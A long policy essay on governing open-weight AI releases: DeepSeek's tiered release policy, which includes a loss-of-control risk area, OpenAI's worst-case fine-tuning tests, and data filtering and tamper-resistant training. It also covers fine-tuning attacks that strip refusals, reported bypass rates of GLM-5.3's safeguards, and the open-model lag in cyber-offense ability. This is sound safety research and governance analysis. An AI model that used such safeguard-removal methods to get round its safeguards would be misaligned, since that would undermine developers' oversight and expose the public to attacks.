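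Some money is available for this. Current AI, a partnership founded at the Paris summit in 2025, is raising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that Current AI's first prototype runs on Apertus. Ai2 has a new computing cluster from the NSF and Nvidia award, and the head of its OLMo team says the group's plans include larger training runs, though Ai2's announcement of the cluster doesn't give their size.

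By contrast, at least ten former Ai2 staff have joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team, according to GeekWire. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Lambert has also left, to run Trillium Labs, a new nonprofit for the open science of frontier AI. Unless governments pay for engineers as well as chips, non-commercial developers will probably keep losing people to companies.

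Training spread across many owners' machines is a more distant possibility. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated contributors on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion fragments of text. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of what Apertus used, and the contributors supplied data-centre GPUs, not home computers. Others have since trained larger models this way. If frontier models were trained this way too, there might be no single developer to sign a pledge. An agreement would have to bind whoever writes the training code, chooses the data and publishes the result.

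### Levers that could reach them

Özcan and colleagues include funders among the groups with a role in governing open-weight models. Funders may be the most effective of these groups at governing non-commercial developers, because few such developers can train a large model without a grant or donated computing time.

**Grant conditions.** Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, is replacing an annual budget with grants for particular proposals. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund is expected to prefer practical applications to new foundation models. A funder with that much influence over what Ai2 builds could also require safety tests before release. There is a precedent in American biology, where federal policy has required institutions to review certain dangerous experiments for over a decade, and those that fail to comply can lose funding. For AI,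 the grant should also state that a developer who withholds a dangerous model has met its obligations, so that developers aren't penalized for caution.

**Conditions on public compute.** France gives researchers free time on its national supercomputers if they agree to publish their results. In 2022, an international collaboration called BigScience used such time to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. A computing centre could also require researchers to test any model above a certain size before releasing it. It would know how much computing power the project had used, which regulators otherwise have to rely on the developer to report. The centre has the most leverage before training starts, but afterwards it can still refuse the team's next application.

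**Ethics review.** Ordinary university review boards are poorly suited to judging model releases. They protect people who take part in experiments, and US rules tell them not to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Since 2020, Stanford has required a broader review for certain AI grants. Researchers must describe the risks to society and how they will reduce them, and they receive the money only after a panel completes its review. This approach could work for model releases if the panel looked again once the model existed, because a model's abilities are hard to predict from a proposal.

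NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks authors what safeguards they have for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Many teams post their weights before reviewers read the paper, so the question often comes too late. Protein designers went further in 2024, when more than a hundred scientists signed voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in their field, including a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They signed as individuals, so the pledge did not depend on a company or an industry body. The developers who meet at the Builders Summit could make similar commitments for language models, and they already plan to draft recommendations for funders.

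## What can an agreement require before weights are released?

An agreement can require a developer to test its model in the form an attacker would use, give outsiders time to repeat the tests, and publish the weights only if the results stay below a limit set in advance. Developers have already done each of these at least once, so none is impractical. The weak point is that, for almost every open-weight release so far, the developer alone has decided whether its model was safe enough to publish.

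### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its Transparency Center, a section of its website, on the evening of 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, it is China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open-weight release. The file was gone the next day, as the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), using a copy that readers had saved. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have explained the removal. It may only be correcting the text, but until the file returns, the policy is better evidence of what DeepSeek thinks it can do than of what it has promised.

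The fullest account comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written for the technology outlet Zhidongxi. DeepSeek begins by committing itself to open weights, then names four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks, particularly large-scale ones;
- chemical and biological risks, meaning that a model makes it easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons;
- harmful manipulation, which covers persuading or deceiving large populations or people who make major decisions;
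- loss of control, in which a model departs from its intended goals and escapes human control.

In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for the planned type of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its tendency to do so, 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the business news outlet Yicai. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but should count for much less in a decision to publish weights, because fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies.

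DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each area separately, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes, so a dangerous strength in one area isn't lost in a mediocre average.

| Tier | Ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment |
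| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigations, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, and the red-line analysis must show a documented margin of safety |

Before publishing the weights of a model in any tier, DeepSeek will test it in all four areas without service-side safeguards. For L2 models, it will favor mitigations that still work after release. An L1 rating means only that a stronger open model already exists, which doesn't make either model safe.

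DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for the red lines. That framework sets five red lines across the four areas.

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. Some members therefore work on the products whose launch they may have to delay. DeepSeek partly addresses this conflict of interest by separating the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases, but both groups work for DeepSeek.

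Finally, each model card must state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, list the risks covered, summarise the results (including any from outside testers) and give reasons for the release. This is the easiest part for outsiders to check, because if DeepSeek's next model card has no such statement, anyone can see that it has not followed its policy.

### How one model would pass through the procedure

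Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model is L3 in cyberattacks because it matches the best closed models that DeepSeek can reach through an API. It is L1 in biology, manipulation and loss of control because it is weaker than the best open-weight model in all three.

That single L3 rating is enough to hold back the whole model, because all of its abilities are in the same weights and DeepSeek can't publish the harmless ones separately. DeepSeek could still approve the model for its own service, where filters can block requests for attacks and staff can watch for misuse.

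To decide about the download, testers turn off the outer filters and rerun the tests. They then estimate the risk, recording how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and how uncertain they are and why. They also record the model's marginal contribution (what it would add to the tools attackers already have) and its cumulative contribution. Here, the marginal contribution would be large because attackers have to get past filters to use the equally capable closed models that already exist. DeepSeek also weighs the benefits for defenders, such as a hospital that could run the model on its own network to look for weaknesses.

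The next step is the red-line analysis. Suppose the red line is a complete attack on a well-defended network without expert help, and the model gets about halfway in a simulation. One evaluator might consider that a safe margin. Another might expect better software tools to let the model complete the attack within a few months, when copies of the weights would be widespread. DeepSeek has set no figure that would settle the disagreement, so the committee would have to set one.

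If the committee finds the safety margin too small, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026). If the committee approves the release, DeepSeek publishes the weights and explains its reasons in the model card, but it can keep the analysis of the safety margin internal.

| Decision | What DeepSeek judges for itself | What outsiders would see |
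|---|---|---|
| Tier | Which models and tests to use for comparison | A summary of the test results |
| Safety margin | How large it must be, and how to measure it | No promise to publish the analysis |
| Mitigations | Whether they will last after release | General information in the model card |
| Staged release | Whether to use one, after considering it | The release itself |
| Approval | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The reasons DeepSeek chooses to give |

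ChinaTechNews observes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. This has advantages, because models quickly outgrow tests and a fixed score could soon be meaningless. But commercial pressure can easily distort judgement that nobody else can examine. Guancha (观察者网) asks how DeepSeek will rate its next major model and what it will do when safety conflicts with profit. An agreement could partly answer these questions by requiring DeepSeek to file its margin analysis with an outside body before release, even if the public never sees it.

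Two gaps in DeepSeek's policy have little to do with secrecy. Its tests without safeguards leave the model's trained refusals in place, and the published accounts of the policy mention no test with those refusals removed. DeepSeek also counts licence and acceptable-use terms among its mitigations for open releases, but it publishes most of its models under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict harmful use. Those models would need a different licence for this measure to have any effect.

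### Testing a deliberately altered model

Users can remove a model's refusals once they have its weights, so OpenAI tested a fine-tuned copy of the larger gpt-oss model before releasing the model in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the work.

In biology, they tested the altered model's knowledge relevant to creating biological threats, including the practical know-how people normally acquire in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, they used hacking-competition exercises and simulated networks. They compared the model with OpenAI's closed o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

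The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "high" risk level in both areas. It did slightly better than the other open-weight models on some biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that releasing it would not substantially advance what open models could do. That comparison was cautious because it set gpt-oss at its most dangerous against competitors' models that nobody had altered in the same way. OpenAI wrote that the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

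The test can't establish the worst case, because someone may later find a better method and a model can become more useful to attackers as the software around it improves. But OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, so its failure to reach the "high" level is meaningful evidence. Outside experts reviewed the method before release. OpenAI did not test manipulation or loss of control in the same way.

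An agreement could have the same aim without requiring developers to publish the training data and settings, which only the outside testers would need. A developer would report which abilities it measured, how hard it tried to increase them, which models it compared against, and what result would have stopped the release.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. The Apertus team tests a version without refusals, and Mistral gave selected testers a less restricted version of Large 4. But since August 2025, no developer of a leading open-weight model seems to have published a test comparable to OpenAI's, although the models have become much stronger.

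### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer whose model fails such a test needs a safeguard that works on other people's machines. Researchers have concentrated on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start and on training it so that fine-tuning is less effective at bringing out harmful abilities.

#### Filtering the training data

The best-known experiment on filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion fragments of text. They trained some on the full collection and others on a version from which they had removed documents that could help someone create a biological threat.

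The researchers used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, then used a small language model to decide which of those to remove. This added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data did little better than guessing on questions about the removed topics, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million fragments of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps, and filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best of those the researchers tested.

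This is an impressive result for such a cheap measure, but the attack's 300 million fragments were only about 0.05% of the text the models had first learned from. A well-funded group could collect more material and train for longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, because they could still read and reason. And at 6.9 billion parameters, they were tiny by 2026 standards. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

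The DNA model Evo 2 gives another reason for caution. Its developers left dangerous viruses out of the training data to keep the model from being able to work with them, but Black and colleagues reported later in 2025 that further training could restore some of that ability. Filtering training data works best when the missing data is hard to find.

Filtering training data is also better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. Finding security flaws is much more like ordinary debugging, so removing that skill would probably make the model worse at programming, which is what many customers want it for. Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless said they will reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release, according to Guancha. It will be worth testing whether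 fine-tuning can undo those reductions.

#### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training works on the finished model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed an influential version in 2024. During this training, the developer makes a copy of the model, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning on it, and measures how much harmful ability the copy gains. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that a copy gains less from the next simulated attack, and repeats the process many times.

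In simplified form, the developer looks for weights *w* that minimise

*K(w) + λ × H(A(w))*

where *K* measures how badly the model does at ordinary tasks, *A(w)* is the model after a simulated attack, and *H* measures the harmful ability it then has. The number *λ* sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance. If it is too low, the safeguard is weak, and if it is too high, nobody will want the model.

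The method at first appeared to withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. A few months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. This weakness is inherent in the method, because a developer can train only against attacks it has thought of and an attacker can try others.

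By early 2026, researchers had begun to agree on how to measure resistance to tampering. A test suite called TamperBench subjects a model to nine kinds of tampering and adjusts each attack to suit the model. TamperBench tested 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences. An agreement could name an independent suite like this one, so that developers can't choose only attacks their models are known to survive.

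Neither safeguard is strong enough to justify publishing a model that would otherwise cross a red line. Filtering seems the more durable of the two, and it fits DeepSeek's preference for measures that last after release. But it has to happen before the main training run, months before anyone can test the model and assign it a tier. An agreement that starts with the release decision would come too late to require filtering, so developers would have to commit to it when they plan training.

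### Waiting, or releasing less

If the evidence is unclear, the developer can postpone the release. A delay helps most against cyberattacks, because trusted defenders can use the new model to find and fix security flaws before attackers have it. For biological risks, a delay mainly allows more testing, so a single waiting period for every kind of risk would make little sense.

Before the waiting period for testing was over, Meta and Mistral each promised to publish a model's weights, which made it harder to change course. An agreement should let developers announce a release date only after testing has finished. It should also start the waiting period when testers receive the final weights, since a developer that keeps changing the model could otherwise use up the period on versions it never publishes.

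A developer that delays a release loses users and income, especially if a competitor releases first. Some companies already accept such losses. Liu (刘) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. OpenAI paused internal training to meet its own safety standards. Both decisions affected training rather than release, but they suggest that a leading developer can absorb the losses from a delay of about two months.

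A developer can also publish something less than its best version. It might release a smaller model from the same family, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, and keep the larger one on its own service. MiniMax reportedly withheld some capabilities from M4, a flagship model whose launch TechNode listed in early December. How much protection this kind of partial release gives depends on where the developer makes the cut:

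- If it holds back tools that surround the model, such as software for running it as an agent, outsiders may be able to build their own.
- If it trains the model not to use a skill, fine-tuning may bring the skill back.
- If the model never learned the skill, an attacker has to supply the missing training.

The word "withheld" could describe any of these. An agreement should require the developer to state which one it means and to test whether outsiders can restore the capability.

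### How outsiders could check

DeepSeek's earlier safety work shows why private testing is not enough. By September 2025 the company had reportedly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Digitimes, relaying a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources, could find no details of the evaluation's scope or timing. DeepSeek may have done careful work, but outsiders could not learn from it or hold the company to the result. The Concordia AI assessment was a large improvement, although it was published after the weights.

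If a developer makes a pre-release promise, outside testers need either the weights or a secure way to fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. They also need to be free to publish their conclusions, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details. If the developer pays them, it should agree on the fee in advance, as DeepSeek did with Concordia AI.

One advantage of open release is that users can check whether the released model is the one that was tested. Before release, a tester can calculate a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file, and publish it with the findings. Anyone who downloads the model can then repeat the calculation and compare the two hashes. Users of a closed model can't do this because they never receive the weights, so they have to trust that the company is still running the tested version.

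Anyone with enough hardware can also repeat the tests after release. If DeepSeek reported that a model failed every serious cyber exercise, and independent researchers found that the same weights passed most of them, the company would have to explain the difference. This check comes too late to prevent the release, but it makes a false report risky for a company that wants people to trust its future reports.

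Advance notice takes less work than full outside testing, and a developer could give it for every strong model. The developer would tell a government testing body the planned release date, the main results and how to obtain access. China's commerce ministry already learns of some planned releases through export registration, though it does not ask for safety results. For a model with strong hacking skills, the developer should also notify a few major software makers so they can prepare fixes. The recipients would have to keep the notice confidential, since news of an unusually capable model could attract thieves while the weights are still secret.

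#### Penalties

None of these requirements can stop a developer willing to break its promise. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which probably matters to a company that sells to banks and ministries, and much less to an anonymous group that posts a model under a new name.

New legislation increasingly uses companies' safety frameworks to hold them to account (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). For example, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework can still be weak, but if it says the developer will test an altered copy before publishing weights, skipping the test breaks the law.

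A voluntary agreement could create penalties by contract. Each signatory might leave a large deposit with an independent trustee and lose the money if it publishes a model without the agreed tests or before the waiting period ends. No current AI agreement seems to include such a deposit. The penalty should apply to breaches that are easy to establish, such as a missing test report or an early release date. A trustee would find it much harder to rule on whether a company had judged a safety margin correctly, and the company could more easily dispute the ruling.

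### If one developer breaks the agreement

Sceptics can object that these requirements fail the first time a developer cheats. A developer that publishes a dangerous model can't take it back, whereas a country that builds forbidden missiles can later dismantle them. One such release makes the capability permanently available, even if every other developer complies.

The objection is right about the particular model, but the agreement could still have been useful, because a later release does less harm than an early one if defenders use the time well. An attack tool published in 2028 will find fewer weaknesses if software makers spent 2027 using closed models to fix them. Developers also make a new decision about releasing each generation of models, so the release of a model that can help with simple intrusions doesn't oblige anyone to publish one that can disable a power grid.

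An agreement that makes each developer less likely to release a dangerous model could delay the first release by years. Suppose ten developers can each build a model with a particular dangerous capability, and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing one in any year. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the first release comes after about a year and a half on average. If an agreement cuts each developer's chance to 2%, the chance of no release in a given year rises to 0.98^10, or about 82%, and the average wait grows to about five and a half years. These figures are only illustrative, because real developers react to one another.

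The permanence of a release also favours a rule that a developer must wait when its testers disagree about whether a model is safe, provided that the rule limits the wait and doesn't require proof that the model is perfectly safe. A developer that wrongly withholds a safe model can still publish the weights a month later, with only a month of use lost, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous one.

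By the same calculation, such an agreement is most fragile when a developer likely to publish stays outside it. Suppose that nine of the ten developers sign and each reduce their yearly chance of publishing to 2%, while the tenth doesn't sign and has a 50% chance. The chance of a year without a release falls to about 42%, and the average wait to about 1.7 years, hardly longer than with no agreement. Persuading the tenth developer to accept even a modest waiting period would do more good than making the rules stricter for the nine signatories.

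## How much does the strongest open-weight model limit other developers' restraint?

The strongest open-weight model limits how long other developers can keep a capability from the public. For hacking skills in 2026, the limit was about four to seven months, however long a closed developer was willing to wait. That is enough time to be useful to defenders, and they would have more if open-weight developers also waited before publishing.

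### How long withholding works

Suppose a closed developer could release a new capability today but withholds it for *D* months, and an open-weight model matches it after *L* months. Restraint then keeps the capability from the public for at most

min(*D*, *L*)

months, the smaller of the two numbers. *L* depends on the fastest open-weight developer, because a single release is enough.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a developer waits a year to release a model with a new cyber capability (*D* = 12), the wait therefore keeps that capability from the public for four to seven months. For the remaining five to eight months, the developer loses income and its customers go without the model, although anyone can download an equivalent. If the developer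 waits only three months, the capability stays out of public hands for all three, because no open model has caught up yet.

Open-weight developers can also lengthen the window. If the fastest of them held back its weights for three months, and nobody else published first, *L* would rise to between seven and ten months. The closed developer's year of waiting would then protect the public three months longer.

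A writer on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, is much more pessimistic. The writer calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. That would be right if *L* were close to zero. But with a gap of four to seven months, the calculation shows only that waiting a year achieves little more than waiting six months. The calculation also applies separately to each new capability, so if closed developers give every new model to trusted defenders first, those defenders can stay a few months ahead of what attackers can download.

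### AISI's estimate

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It matched each to an older closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between the two releases.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 called for at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text). GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

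The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks. When a model stalls, testers also can't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

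The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open models, because it did not tune them for the tests. The cyber ranges had no active defenders, so success in them does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

Other groups have reached similar figures with different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI and places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. It also found that the length of hacking task a model can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one.

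### Looking back and looking forward

AISI's estimate measures the gap between today's open model and an older closed one. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long open models will take to catch up with it, and the two gaps can differ if progress speeds up or slows down. *How far behind are open models?* raises this problem, along with a bias in such comparisons. The first model to pass a threshold often does so partly by luck, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models may seem to pass it earlier than they really do.

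In July, open models were still well short of the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April, and AISI would not predict whether they would repeat it. In a joint British and American test that NIST, the US standards agency, published that month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

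AISI found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new, better-protected ranges (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights in November, so the gap was about five months. In December, AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while open models had become more capable.

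Closed models have advanced further since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, broke into AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, an open-weight model will be able to do this in the first half of 2027.

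### Does an equal score mean equal danger?

The calculation treats a capability as something an open model either has or lacks, but results can differ between tests. In August, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that this was higher than the score of Anthropic's Fable 5. On that test alone, *L* would seem to have fallen to about two months. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but behind the leading models.

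Tests that have become too easy can hide large differences between models. Epoch AI explains that people underestimated Mythos Preview partly because it and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on the tests available at first. Newer tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning a flaw into a working attack. An open model that scores as well as a closed one on an easy test may therefore be much less dangerous. A closed model can also get a low score on a task it may be able to do because it refuses to attempt it.

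The gap also differs by subject, and researchers disagree about how. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's AI testing centre, puts the model six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI found an average overall lag of four months in early 2026, while Barry later found a longer lag of six to seven months in hacking. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. None of these figures covers biology, so a developer that withholds a model because of biological risks can't assume that open-weight models will catch up within four to seven months.

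#### Hardware and skill

The most capable open models are large. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as belonging to the three-trillion-parameter class, which is far too big for a home computer. It will be some time before everyone can run such a model at their desk, as the Lawfare writer imagines. Size is less of an obstacle to an organised group. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is fewer than half as many as Muse Spark Open, which can run on two high-end desktop computers.

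Attackers can also rent the computing power. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those costs, an attacker can afford many failed attempts. For most criminals, the main reason to own the hardware would be privacy.

The skill required is a more serious obstacle, but ready-made software has reduced it. Security professionals built programs that direct a model through an attack to test their clients' defences, and criminals now use the same programs.

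### Attackers already use open models

Some of the best evidence of real use comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reported in November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

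The rise began within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the NCSC did not attribute it to any particular model. It did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed models, so some of the rise may come from closed models. Attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and the NCSC said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

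Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain most from a model they can run privately for many different tasks, even if better closed models exist. If most attacks need only a moderately good model, withholding the newest one does little to prevent them. Restraint still matters for attacks that older models can't carry out, such as those on better-protected networks.

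### What defenders gain from a few months

Even a short delay in releasing a model widely can help defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3, released about five months later, the first open model with similarly strong cyber abilities. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

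Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and benefits if people regard its cautious release as a success. Their account of GLM-5.3's abilities is easier to trust because US government testers and Irregular also rated it the strongest open model for hacking at the time. The number of vulnerabilities found is a less reliable measure of what the delay achieved, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

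That last step can be slow enough to waste much of the advantage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. A fix can therefore help attackers in the days before it reaches users. Four months of early access helps a company that updates its software overnight more than a hospital that updates twice a year.

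Open models help defenders too, as Fasano and colleagues accept. A small security team not invited to join Project Glasswing could first work with comparable abilities when GLM-5.3 came out. When closed developers hold back a model, they give the advantage to the defenders they choose, who are probably large software companies more often than small charities or town councils.

### Judging a release by what it adds

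Developers often judge a release by how much risk it adds beyond that of models already available. This comparative-risk reasoning makes sense for a single release. If attackers can already download a model that writes a certain kind of malware, a second model with the same skill helps them little. Withholding it would deprive honest users of a useful tool while barely improving safety.

This reasoning causes problems when many developers follow it in turn. Suppose testers score how much a model helps attackers from 0 to 100, and the strongest open model scores 30. A comparative rule allows a developer to publish a model that scores no more than 10 points above the strongest open model. An absolute red line bars everyone from publishing a model that scores above 60.

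| Developer | Strongest open model so far | New model | Comparative rule | Red line at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | Publish | Publish |
| B | 40 | 50 | Publish | Publish |
| C | 50 | 60 | Publish | Publish |
| D | 60 | 70 | Publish | Withhold |
| E | 70 | 80 | Publish | Withhold |

Each developer adds only 10 points, but together they raise the level by 50. The comparative rule would have stopped A if A had begun with a model that scored 80. The red line stops D because the limit stays at 60 regardless of what other developers have done.

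A stricter comparative rule would slow the rise but might not stop it. Suppose a developer may publish a model only if it is no more dangerous than the strongest open one, but tests can't detect a difference of 5 points or less. A model that scores 35 can then pass as equal to one that scores 30, and the next developer compares its model with the one that scored 35. Errors of this kind seem likely, given how much GLM-5.3's results on CyberGym differed from its results on multi-stage attacks.

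Comparisons based only on capability also leave out how easy a model is to run. If the strongest open model has three trillion parameters and a new one does equally well with 30 billion, many more people could run the new one privately, yet it would count as adding no risk under the comparative rule.

The best objection to a red line is that it does much less good after one developer crosses it. If a model that scores 70 on a test of a dangerous capability is already public, a developer that withholds a model scoring 65 loses users and barely reduces the danger. An agreement could let an outside body grant an exception after confirming that the capability is available elsewhere. Developers should not make that decision alone, because each of them benefits from concluding that the line no longer matters.

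DeepSeek's policy applies red lines only to its upper two tiers. This leaves a gap if the strongest open model has itself crossed a red line, because a slightly weaker model would then get only an ordinary assessment.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some closed developers' safety frameworks take into account what other developers do. The clearest example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI announced a new version in April 2025, it said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has really changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

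That last condition is weak when the other developer has published weights, because almost any filter on OpenAI's service would be more than that developer can apply to downloaded copies. The condition about overall risk limits OpenAI more, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

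These clauses have a reasonable purpose, because a company that kept expensive safeguards after they had stopped protecting anyone could lose customers to a less careful competitor. But the clauses also mean that one open release can weaken protections on closed models that many more people use. Each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next one a reason to follow, so the effect could spread.

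An agreement could limit this by narrowing such clauses. The company would have to show that the open model provides the same dangerous help in practice, using tests that are still hard enough to separate strong models from weaker ones. It could then relax only the safeguard that the open release had made useless, so an open model that helps with hacking would not justify relaxing protections against biological weapons.

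### What could widen the gap

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so anything that slows them also tends to increase *L*. The best-known obstacle is access to chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Given that difference in computing power, a gap of only four to seven months suggests that chip limits have slowed Chinese developers less than supporters of the limits hoped.

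Chip limits may matter more as developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on training after the initial phase. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in July, and the extra training was apparently enough to bring it level with a June model by autumn. A developer with fewer chips has to choose between this kind of improvement and training a new model.

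The other obstacle is tighter protection against distillation. Closed developers can ban accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk to train another model, or show users less of a model's reasoning. Reports in November 2026 said that such pressures were delaying Chinese releases, though it is unclear by how much. Moonshot had promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and they came out that month.

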